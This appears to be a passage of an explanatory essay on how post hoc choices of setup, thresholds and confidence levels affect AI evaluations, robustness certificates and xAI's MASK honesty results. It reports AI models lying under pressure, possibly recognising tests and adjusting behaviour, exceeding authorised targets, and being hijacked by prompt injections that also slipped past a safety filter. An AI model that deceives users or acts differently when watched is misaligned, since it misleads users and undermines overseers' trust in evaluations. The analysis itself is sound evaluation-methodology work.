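Picking the best run matters much less than picking the setup. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI's announcement gave the highest adapted score. The six adapted scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so picking the highest added about 3 points at most, while the choice of setup added 37.

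#### Who looks for a better setup?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's researchers examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts because its low score puzzled them. They found that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Turning on two memory settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

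OpenAI made this choice after seeing the results, but it has a good defence because ChatGPT and its coding tool already used both settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, takes a similar view. He accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all users and weren't developed for the benchmark, but not software built to solve it. That rule is helpful because anyone can apply it without knowing the scores.

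Even justified corrections can bias results if researchers look for faults only when they dislike a score. In ordinary capability tests, this pushes scores up, because companies investigate low ones. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a low score is good news, so a company has less reason to check whether the setup held the model back. If ARC-AGI-3 had tested a dangerous skill, using only the standard setup would have understated GPT-6 Astra's ability by 37 points.

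Rules for retrying can also become part of the setup. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first ran each public game with Claude Opus 4.8. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with Claude Fable 5 and kept the higher score. They disclosed this rule and applied it to every game, but it can only raise the total. It also depends on the score, which a player normally doesn't know, so someone using the same system on a new problem couldn't tell which attempts to repeat.

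### Is it scheming?

The hardest choice is deciding what the behaviour in a transcript is evidence of. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and research on scheming risks the same mistakes. They want researchers to state clear hypotheses and include control conditions, in which the supposed cause of the behaviour is absent.

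Kumarage and colleagues' study answers part of this criticism because it uses 1,052 scenarios and a fixed checklist rather than anecdotes. But it also shows why controls matter. In one scenario, the model has to coordinate three colleagues before a product launch. The prompt tells it to manage their perspectives so that they reach agreement, and to explain how its framing of each meeting will influence the next. On the checklist, planning to use the order of the meetings to bias the colleagues counts as a warning sign. A model could meet that criterion largely by following the prompt. Running the same scenario without those instructions would show how much of the behaviour comes from the model.

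Evaluations also need hypotheses stated in advance. Detection rates were lowest, averaging 29%, in scenarios designed to test whether models notice that they are being evaluated. Kumarage and colleagues think the low rate more likely reflects models recognising the test and adjusting their behaviour than lower risk. They could be right, but a high rate would also have counted as evidence of risk. Unless researchers say beforehand which result would count against scheming, they have no basis for treating any result as evidence against it.

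A reasonable reply to Summerfield and colleagues is that a single well-documented transcript can prove a model is capable of something, and a company deciding whether to release the model may need to know that long before anyone has a good theory. Developers can also measure harmful behaviour without settling what the model intended. OpenAI's test, for example, counts how often a model goes beyond its authorised target, which is a problem whether or not the model was scheming. This reply works for claims that something can happen, but claims about how often or why it happens still need the controls.

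## Certificates: choosing the confidence level, the radius or the level set

A certificate is a proved statement about how a system behaves. Some certificates are unconditional, like the stable regions of Ledesma Martin and Pauli. Those for large neural networks usually hold only with a stated probability, because the proof relies on a random sample. The proof also assumes that the developer made certain choices before sampling. If the developer makes any of them afterwards, the formula still gives the same number, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

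### Randomized smoothing

People can often make an image classifier change its answer by altering an image too slightly for anyone to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to prove that no alteration below a certain size will change the answer. Their method lets the classifier vote on many noisy copies of the image:

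1. The developer picks a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the random noise added to each pixel value.
2. The classifier labels 100 noisy copies, and the most common label becomes the candidate.
3. The classifier labels 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and the developer counts the votes for the candidate.
4. From this count, the developer computes p, a lower bound on the candidate's long-run share of the vote, at 99.9% confidence.
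5. If p is above 50%, the certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Otherwise the method abstains.

The radius limits the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixels. A radius of 1.0 covers turning one pixel from black to white, or changing 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for "cat" at σ = 0.5, then p is about 98.9%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.29 and the radius is about 1.1.

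An alteration of size d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case this lowers the candidate's share from p to Φ(z − d/σ), where z = Φ⁻¹(p). The candidate keeps its majority as long as d is less than σz, the certified radius. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, the bound depends only on the vote share, the noise level and the size of the alteration, so it holds for any classifier.

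The separate votes in step 2 prevent a small post hoc choice. If two labels would tie in the long run and the developer picked whichever one won the 100,000 votes, either label could lead to a false certificate, doubling the probability of one from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The confidence level has little effect on the radius here, and the noise level matters much more. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence, and lowering the confidence to 95% would raise this limit only to 4.0σ.

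### A curve that no model achieves

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Heavier noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise, so lighter noise works better at small radii. Cohen and colleagues summarised their ImageNet results using the best noise level for each radius.

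| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

They state this openly and also plot each noise level separately. But anyone who copies the certified accuracies into a comparison as if they came from one system will be describing a system that doesn't exist. The model that certifies 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 can't certify any image beyond 0.95 (3.8 × 0.25), so its certified accuracy at the other three radii is zero. (The third row probably contains a misprint. A model with σ = 0.50 can't certify beyond 1.9, so the 19% presumably belongs to the model with σ = 1.00.)

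Each figure would be about the same on new images, so there is little inflation in the sense used here. Picking the best of a few noise levels on 500 test images adds at most a point or two to each figure. The exaggeration comes from combining the figures, because a user has to choose one noise level before knowing how large an attack will be.

### Choosing the noise for each image

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the noise level giving the largest radius varies a lot from image to image. Trying several levels on each image and keeping the best result can therefore give larger radii, but it also gives every image several chances of getting a certificate by luck. A stricter confidence level for each try would fix this.

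A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the same noise for the original image and the altered one. If the system chooses σ based on the image it receives, an attacker who alters the image may also change σ. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns of the same problem.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) showed that methods of this kind lacked a valid proof, and calculated how little the noise may vary. Suppose 99.9% of the votes on a CIFAR-10 image go to one label. With a constant σ of 0.5, that is more than enough to certify a radius of 1. With variable noise, the certificate fails if any image within that distance has a σ below 95.3% of the original's. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. These limits are optimistic, because meeting them is necessary for a certificate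 but not sufficient.

The limits are so strict because images consist of so many numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35. Noise that is 5% weaker has a length of about 26.3. The two ranges barely overlap, so a worst-case classifier could distinguish the two noise levels and vote differently for each.

There are now two repairs. Súkeník and colleagues let σ change only very slowly between neighbouring images and computed a radius that allows for the change. This reduced some of the problems of ordinary smoothing, though they say the design needs more work. Sun and colleagues proved that σ can vary freely between images as long as it is constant within the certified radius of each image. They use one smoothed classifier to pick σ and certify that small alterations to the image won't change the choice. A second smoothed classifier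 then labels the image using that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii.

Each of the two certificates gets half of the permitted 0.1% error. With 100,000 votes, this reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of 16% to 20% over earlier per-image methods at radii from 0.5 to 1.0. Their method needs about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

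Developers might also be tempted to keep adding votes until the radius is large enough. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) keeps the guarantee valid when they do this by using confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, its best method needed an average of 531 votes per image, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method.

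### Safe sets for robots

Engineers face a similar choice when they certify a robot's safe states. Reachability analysis gives each state a value, which is positive if some way of steering from there avoids a collision. Exact calculation becomes impractical when a state has more than about five dimensions, so engineers train a neural network to approximate the value. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, set the safety margin described earlier, the cutoff δ above which a state counts as safe, as follows:

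1. Draw N random states whose learned value is above δ. In the first round, draw from all states.
2. Simulate the robot from each state, steering as the network recommends.
3. If any simulation ends in a collision, raise δ to the highest learned value among the states that led to one. Return to step 1 and draw fresh states.
4. Stop when N fresh states lead to no collisions.

Lin and Bansal wanted at most ε = 0.1% of the final set to be unsafe, with a probability of β = 10⁻¹⁶ that the guarantee fails. Their formula for the number of states per round, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), gives 75,683. For a simple car and a deliberately undertrained network, the procedure took four rounds.

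They then tested each certified set on a million fresh states. The violation rate was 0.0003% for this car, 0.0032% for the same car with a well-trained network, and 0.0005% for both a group of three cars and a landing rocket. The claimed limit of 0.1% was at least 30 times each of these rates, so it understated the sets' safety.

### The binomial bound

A later paper from the same group, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allows for some violations in the sample. If k of N sampled states are unsafe, the upper bound on the true violation rate is the ε that solves

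Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β

The left side is the probability of k or fewer violations if the true rate is ε. With no violations, the equation reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ = β. For 1,000 samples at 95% confidence, the bound is 0.30% with no violations, 0.47% with one and 0.63% with two. (The earlier figure of 0.37% for 1,000 harmless answers came from a two-sided interval.)

The bound assumes a single candidate set, chosen before sampling. Suppose a developer tests 50 unrelated candidates, each with a true violation rate of 0.4%. Each has a 1.8% chance of passing 1,000 samples without a violation, but there is a 60% chance that at least one of the 50 will. The developer would certify that candidate as below 0.30%, although its true rate is 0.4%. Dividing the 5% allowed error probability among the 50 candidates corrects for this and raises the bound for a candidate with no violations to 0.69%.

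#### Why a fixed rule needs no correction

A developer who considers 50 cutoffs on one learned function needs no such correction if they decide in advance to take the largest set without violations. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 states from the whole region and sets δ to the highest learned value among the unsafe ones. A new state can contradict the certificate only if it is unsafe and has an even higher learned value. By the reasoning that gave 1 in 11 for an eleventh harmless prompt, the chance of this averages at most 1 in 1,001. The 95% bound is 0.30%, the same as for a single set, regardless of the number of possible cutoffs.

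This 0.30% is a share of all the states sampled, so if the chosen set contains 60% of them, up to 0.5% of the set may be unsafe. Lin and Bansal avoid this by drawing fresh states from inside each new set. Their procedure gives the network several chances to pass, but 75,683 states are about twice as many as the binomial bound requires, so a few extra chances don't weaken the guarantee.

The argument fails if the developer looks at the counts and then decides how many violations to tolerate. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* presents this after-the-fact trade-off as an advantage. In its three-car example, tolerating some violations enlarged the safe set's volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the share of the set guaranteed to be safe fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%. But its theorem covers one set at a time, so the guarantee needs a correction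 if an engineer picks an attractive point from the whole trade-off curve.

The correction barely raises the bound when the sample is large and β is very small. In one of the paper's examples, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states were unsafe, which bounds the violation rate at 0.0265%. Dividing β by 1,000 to cover 1,000 cutoffs raises the bound to 0.0272%. With 1,000 samples, none of them unsafe, and 95% confidence, the same correction would raise the bound from 0.30% to 0.99%.

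Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, build the correction into their method, which draws on the Learn then Test framework. They fix a list of cutoffs in advance, divide β equally among them, and take the largest set that passes. The division is valid however closely the results are related, so they can reuse one batch of simulations for every cutoff. By their sample-size formula, testing 100 cutoffs instead of one at β = 10⁻⁶ requires only a third more simulations.

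Engineers can also enlarge the safe set by improving the learned function. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes* describes a simulated rocket landing among no-go zones in which no set met the paper's standard of 99.99% safety. Retraining the network on simulated outcomes produced a set with a volume of 0.19 that met it.

#### Choosing the size of the test

A larger test gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to pass, as *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) notes about a method in which one failure invalidates the certificate. If 0.1% of states are unsafe, a set has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 samples without a violation but only a 0.7% chance of passing 5,000. A developer who picks the sample size after seeing the results can always end the test just before the first violation. The developer therefore has to fix the sample size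 in advance, unless they use a method designed for flexible stopping, such as confidence sequences.

### Choosing the confidence level afterwards

A developer can also keep the same certificate and results and change only the confidence level. Hemerik and Koning (2024), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, explain why ordinary tests don't allow this. They imagine a researcher in a field with two accepted significance levels, 5% and 0.5%. She computes her p-value first, then uses the 0.5% level if the p-value is low enough and the 5% level otherwise.

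If there is no real effect, she still gets a false positive only 5% of the time. But she reports some of these at the 0.5% level, which makes them look much stronger than they would at 5%. To measure this, Hemerik and Koning give each false positive a weight of 1 divided by the claimed level, and every other result a weight of zero. If she had fixed the level in advance, the average weight would be 1. With her rule, it is 0.005/0.005 + 0.045/0.05 = 1.9. If she can claim any level down to the p-value itself, the average is infinite.

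These weights matter because people take bigger risks when the evidence looks stronger. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, gives the example of officials who could vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40 or the whole population. If the vaccine doesn't work, these actions lose 20, 100 and 500 units. The officials want to keep the average loss from a useless vaccine to one unit, so they require p-values of 5%, 1% and 0.2%. Each threshold would meet this limit if its action were the only one available. But if the officials take the most drastic action whose threshold is met, the average loss is 2.6 units.

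Hemerik and Koning argue that most fields avoid this problem only because everyone uses the same level. Certificates have no standard level. Cohen and colleagues used 99.9% confidence, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray suggest a failure probability such as 10⁻⁶, and Lin and Bansal used 10⁻¹⁶. The choice matters most for small samples, where the bound changes a lot with the confidence level.

#### E-values

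E-values let a researcher choose the level α after seeing the results. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. In that case, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 and at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 200. The researcher rejects the hypothesis at level α only if the e-value is at least 1/α. If each false positive is given a weight of 1/α, its weight is therefore no larger than its e-value. However the researcher chose α, the average weight can't exceed 1 over all tests of true hypotheses, counting tests without a false positive as 0.

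Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 0.4% of a robot's certified states are unsafe, and expects the true rate to be about 0.1%. A suitable e-value is the probability of the observed number of unsafe states if the rate is 0.1%, divided by its probability if the rate is 0.4%. The table shows how confidently the developer could claim a rate below 0.4% after sampling 1,000 states.

| Unsafe states found | E-value | Confidence from the e-value | Confidence from the binomial bound |
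|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | 95.1% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 80.2% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 20.5% | 76.2% |

The binomial figures are higher, but the developer can rely on them only if it fixed the confidence level in advance. With e-values, the developer can see the count before deciding whether to claim 95% or 80% confidence. This flexibility requires more data. Reaching 98.2% confidence with this e-value would take about 1,330 samples without a violation instead of 1,000.

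The developer must still choose the e-value formula before seeing the data, as Grünwald stresses. A different formula, which assumes a true rate of zero, would give an e-value of 55 for a clean sample, and hence the full 98.2% confidence, but an e-value of zero after a single violation. A developer who chose between the two formulas after seeing the number of violations would lose the guarantee.

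Grünwald gives a more general estimate of the loss of precision. For the average of normally distributed data, a 95% confidence interval based on e-values is about 1.4 times as wide as the standard one, so matching the standard interval's precision takes nearly twice as much data. He considers this worthwhile because his intervals also remain valid if the researcher didn't plan the sample size in advance. But he acknowledges that many problems with standard p-values don't have e-values yet. The guarantee also holds only on average, so it allows an occasional false claim at a very high confidence level, as long as such claims are rare enough.

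E-values may be hard to avoid if the level is to be chosen after the results. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) proved that a p-value stays valid for any level chosen afterwards only if its reciprocal is an e-value. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) found that good tests of this kind must be based on e-values.

*Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. In this method, the user fixes the size of the set and the data determine the error level. This would suit a reviewer who has time to check only three possible diagnoses.

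### What a valid certificate leaves open

Even a certificate free of post hoc choices covers only the threat its theorem describes. Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise covers changes to the pixels up to a limited total size. Rotating a picture slightly can change thousands of pixels, and the total change can exceed any certified radius, though it would hardly bother a person. A certified radius also doesn't show that the label is correct, since a classifier can give the same wrong label throughout the radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can often make the system abstain with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, by pushing the vote close to a tie.

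Robot certificates depend on the simulator. Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances, such as gusts of wind, to future work. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray include disturbances but assume a known limit on how far these can push the robot off course. They also treat every obstacle as a disc and assume that the robot's sensors detect any obstacle within range. If a real robot breaks one of these assumptions, running more simulations won't make the certificate valid for it.

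The guarantee also leaves room for a small unsafe region, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) acknowledges this about its own sampling method. Lin and Bansal's violation rate is the share of violations among states drawn at random from the certified set, but robots don't visit states at random. The set can meet a 0.1% limit even if a doorway makes up 0.1% of it and every state in that doorway leads to a collision. A delivery robot might go through that doorway on every trip.

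## Capability and risk thresholds in company safety frameworks

Companies usually support a decision to release a model with a policy rather than a proof. Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, which describes the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. Some frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. Some contain risk thresholds, such as the largest share of harmful requests that a released model may answer. The same company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results, so it can change a threshold after seeing how its model did.

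Changing a threshold affects whether a test result counts as good enough, but it doesn't inflate the result. A model that lies on 43% of test questions will probably lie on about 43% of similar questions next time, whatever the pass mark. Testing the model again on fresh questions can't show whether 43% is good enough.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers an unusually well-documented example. It published a numerical condition for releasing its Grok models, followed by a series of dated test results that anyone can compare with it.

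### A draft with blanks

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that left the choice of thresholds to a later version, and said it planned to release an update within three months. The draft had an X in place of each number, followed by an example. For MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the example was a dishonesty rate below 50%.

MASK has 1,000 questions. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company describes a procedure with three steps:

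1. The model answers in a situation where lying would be useful.
2. The tester asks about the same fact in a separate, neutral situation to find out what the model believes.
3. The tester compares the two answers.

Suppose the model plays a salesperson whose product has a known fault. If it tells a customer the product has no fault but acknowledges the fault when asked neutrally, it has lied. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so a model can lower its rate by dodging questions as well as by telling the truth.

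The draft also gave example marks for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. The table shows five of these marks next to the scores xAI later published for the version of Grok 4 it sells to developers.

| Test | Example mark in the draft | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory problems) | 15% | 35.4%, best model | 60% |
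| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology, multiple choice) | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 | 87% |
| BioLP-bench (mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 38.4%, average expert | 47% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35%, best model in ten attempts | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity, multiple choice) | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 | 79% |

Grok 4 scored above every example mark, but this doesn't show that it would have failed. xAI removed the safeguards for these tests, and a model whose safeguards made it refuse most virology questions would get a low score even if it could answer them correctly. The example marks probably applied to models with safeguards, since xAI described them as thresholds for reducing the risk of malicious use, and older models had already beaten four of the five when xAI wrote the draft.

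The draft wouldn't have covered Grok 4. xAI meant it for future models not yet in development, and later disclosed that it had started training Grok 4 around September 2024.

### The threshold and the result on one day

xAI missed its three-month target. By July 2025 it had released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. On 20 August, xAI (2025) published the finished framework, with two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to lie on fewer than 1 in 2 MASK questions, and it had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model card with the same date gave Grok 4's dishonesty rate as 43%.

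With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so Grok 4 didn't get below 50% by luck. Grok 4 had been public for more than a month, so xAI could have known its score before settling on the 50% threshold, but the dates don't establish whether the score determined that choice.

xAI is unlikely to have picked 50% to fit Grok 4's final score, because the February draft already gave that number as an example months before Grok 4's release. But xAI could still have used Grok 4's results to decide which examples to keep. It made the MASK threshold, which Grok 4 met, a condition for release. It dropped the six thresholds for dangerous abilities and four for the model's values, such as how readily the model lets people change those values.

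xAI had a reasonable alternative to the knowledge tests. A model that helps biologists will know a lot of biology, so a high score doesn't show that it will help a terrorist. Counting how many restricted questions a model answers is a more direct way to find out whether its safeguards work. But xAI didn't report that count for Grok 4. It reported that the model answered almost none of a much broader set of harmful requests, which isn't the measure it had chosen for the threshold.

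The framework's wording also became looser. In the draft, xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if a model's scores were within the stated thresholds. In August, it wrote that the need for some safeguards may depend on how a model scores. Both versions allow xAI to release a model if the expected benefits outweigh the risks identified by one benchmark.

### A model above the threshold

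Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. Chance can't explain a result almost 22 points above the limit. xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but didn't mention the 1-in-2 condition.

xAI suggested that its safety training may have contributed to the high rate, because it taught the model to answer every request that didn't show a clear intention to do something prohibited. It also gave two reasons for thinking the model was safe to release. It expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant, so it didn't consider the MASK result a serious concern. And the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, which xAI took as evidence that the overall risk was low.

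The argument from intended use has some force, since MASK tests conversation and most programmers don't ask a coding tool to act as a salesperson. But xAI noted in the same card that people could use the model for general chat. Honesty matters in programming too, because a user may rely on the model to report which tests it ran or which files it changed.

Another result in the card seems more worrying for a coding tool. When the model was tested using tools, malicious instructions hijacked it 26.9% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI's framework had no threshold for this test.

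xAI could have invoked the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh the risk. It would then have had to state that the model had missed the threshold and argue that releasing it was still worthwhile. Instead, readers could discover the miss only by comparing two documents.

### When the mode decides the verdict

In September 2025, xAI released Grok 4 Fast, which can answer with or without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without it, so the model met the condition only with reasoning.

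Adding an instruction to answer truthfully lowered these rates to 21% and 54%. xAI didn't include such an instruction in the deployed model, although it had stated in its framework that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users. Instead, xAI recommended that developers add one where truthfulness is especially important. Grok 4's rate of 43% came from a model that already had an instruction to be honest. A condition of "under 50% on MASK" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the mode and the instructions.

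xAI released Grok 4.1 in November. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports lying rates of 49% with reasoning and 46% without, just under the 50% limit. If a model's true rate were exactly 50%, a test with 1,000 questions would give 49% or less more than a quarter of the time. xAI didn't require any margin for this sampling error. It wrote that honesty training had reduced the model's lying, but both rates were higher than Grok 4's.

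The same card finally included figures that come close to measuring the other condition, the limit of 1 in 20 on restricted questions. A filter meant to block these questions missed 3% of those about biology and none of those about chemistry. When the questions came with a prompt injection, text designed to override the model's instructions, the filter missed 20% in biology and 12% in chemistry. xAI hadn't specified whether the 1-in-20 limit applied under attack. The filter's miss rate in biology would be within the limit without an attack and above it with one, though the model itself might refuse some of the questions that the filter missed.

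xAI also corrected an earlier mistake. Its previous cards had described a test of harmful requests in several languages, but the company had by mistake run only the English ones. This was unrelated to any threshold, and it shows that a result can change for innocent reasons after publication.

xAI published results on the original MASK for six combinations of model and mode, and two exceeded the limit. It didn't mention the limit in any of the cards. But when xAI (2025) revised its framework on 30 December, partly to comply with a new California law, it kept both numerical conditions unchanged. If it had been trying to make its record look better, this would have been an obvious time to loosen them.

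### From 43% to 0.67%

xAI changed its dishonesty test before it changed the threshold. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK but didn't describe the modification. It compared this with 43% for Grok 4 and concluded that the new model was significantly more honest, possibly because it followed instructions better.

That comparison is sound only if Grok 4 also took the modified test. xAI didn't say whether it did, and 43% is the figure it had already published for the original test. Grok 4.20 can also work as a team of several agents, but xAI gave no result for that mode because MASK requires instructions that interfere with those of the individual agents.

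xAI replaced its framework on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). The new text has no MASK condition and no numerical limit on answers to restricted questions. xAI still refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins, but gives no numbers for them. It bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

The company, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 eight days later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, it reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on a test called MASK-Rectified. It described this figure as a release indicator and not a pass/fail result. For the next model, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a rate of 1.90%, after a correction five days after the card first came out. (Grok 4.7 has since followed, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches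 Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.)

| Date of card | Model and mode | Test | Dishonesty rate | xAI's published limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | MASK | 43% | Under 50% |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% | Under 50% |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | MASK | 47% | Under 50% |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | MASK | 63% | Under 50% |
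| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | MASK | 49% | Under 50% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | MASK | 46% | Under 50% |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20, single agent | Modified MASK | 27% | Under 50% |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
| 17 August 2026 (revised) | Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

#### The reason for regrading

SpaceXAI explains that MASK-Rectified no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role instead of stating a real belief. This objection to the original test is sensible, because a model told to play a salesperson may treat the exchange as fiction, and an actor reading lines isn't lying. The objection doesn't depend on how Grok models scored, and would be equally valid if they had all scored 5%.

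However, the new rule may also exclude some of the behaviour that matters. If a shop uses Grok as a sales assistant, the customer can't see the instructions and may not know that the model is playing a part, so a false statement about the product still misleads them. Whoever grades the answers has to decide when role-play is obvious, and that decision could change the rate a great deal, much like the choice of a judge's cutoff.

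Nobody outside SpaceXAI can tell how much of the drop from 43% to 0.67% came from the new grading and how much from more honest models. The company could find out by regrading Grok 4's old answers under the new rule. If the rate fell to around 1%, the rule would explain nearly all of the drop. If it stayed near 40%, most of the improvement would be real. SpaceXAI could also publish Grok 4.5's score under the original rule.

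Regrading also made the old threshold useless. A 50% limit might catch a model that lies constantly on the original test, but almost any model would pass it on a test where recent models score 1% or 2%. Grok 4.6's rate is nearly three times Grok 4.5's, yet both would pass. SpaceXAI therefore had good reason to drop the 50% limit, but it could have replaced it with a much lower one.

### Below an unstated threshold

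Later safety claims are hard to check when a framework's thresholds have no numbers. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI states that the model's dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry is below the safety thresholds in its framework. It cites the June version, which doesn't give a score for any threshold. Grok 4.6 got 67.4% on the virology test, where expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Readers can't tell whether the model would have crossed the threshold at 70%, at 90% or not at any score.

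It can also be unclear whether a score comes from a model with safeguards. In the July card, SpaceXAI said Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% on WMDP-Bio with its standard safeguards on. In August, it repeated the figure in a section where results came from tests without safeguards unless otherwise stated.

A model's score can depend heavily on whether it is tested with safeguards. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, SpaceXAI listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 0% in July because the model had refused every task. In August, it used Anthropic's own result without safeguards, which was 78.1%. The model would have been below a capability threshold of 50% in July and above it in August.

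Still, xAI doesn't seem to have removed its numerical conditions to let a failing model pass. Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions, and Grok 4.6 refused all of them. If these questions resemble the ones in the old benchmark, both models would have met the 1-in-20 limit. SpaceXAI hasn't published the models' MASK scores under the old grading, so it is unknown whether they would have met the old MASK limit.

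### Thresholds at other companies

Other leading companies define many of their thresholds in words. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* that the model was very capable at cybersecurity but didn't reach "High", a level OpenAI had defined in its Preparedness Framework before it tested the model. Google DeepMind similarly describes "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards.

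When a company defines a threshold in words, it can decide after the test whether a model's scores amount to the ability described. Two careful people could disagree about the same scores. A published definition therefore limits what a company can claim, but less tightly than a number does.

Anthropic has used more numerical thresholds. Its system cards include them for particular tests, and a score below the threshold helps to rule out a dangerous ability. When a threshold first appears in the same document as the result, outsiders can't verify which came first, even if Anthropic chose the threshold months earlier. Once a system card has included a threshold, readers can check whether the company applies it to the next model. Anthropic also revised the policy behind these decisions in February 2026, so comparisons across that date have to account for changes in both the policy and the thresholds.

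Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, has criticised the companies for not explaining how their test results support their conclusions. A company may report high scores on tests of dangerous abilities and then conclude, without explanation, that the model is safe. If it never states what score would have changed its mind, it can reach the same conclusion from almost any result without even choosing a threshold afterwards. STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests, is one attempt to address this problem.

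xAI's cards contain examples of both good and bad practice here. After Grok 4 outperformed experts on biology tests, xAI accepted that the model had dangerous knowledge and relied on filters to keep users from getting it. That is a clear argument, and someone could test the filters. For Grok Code Fast 1, it reported a high dishonesty rate and concluded that this wasn't a serious concern, but it didn't indicate what rate would have been.

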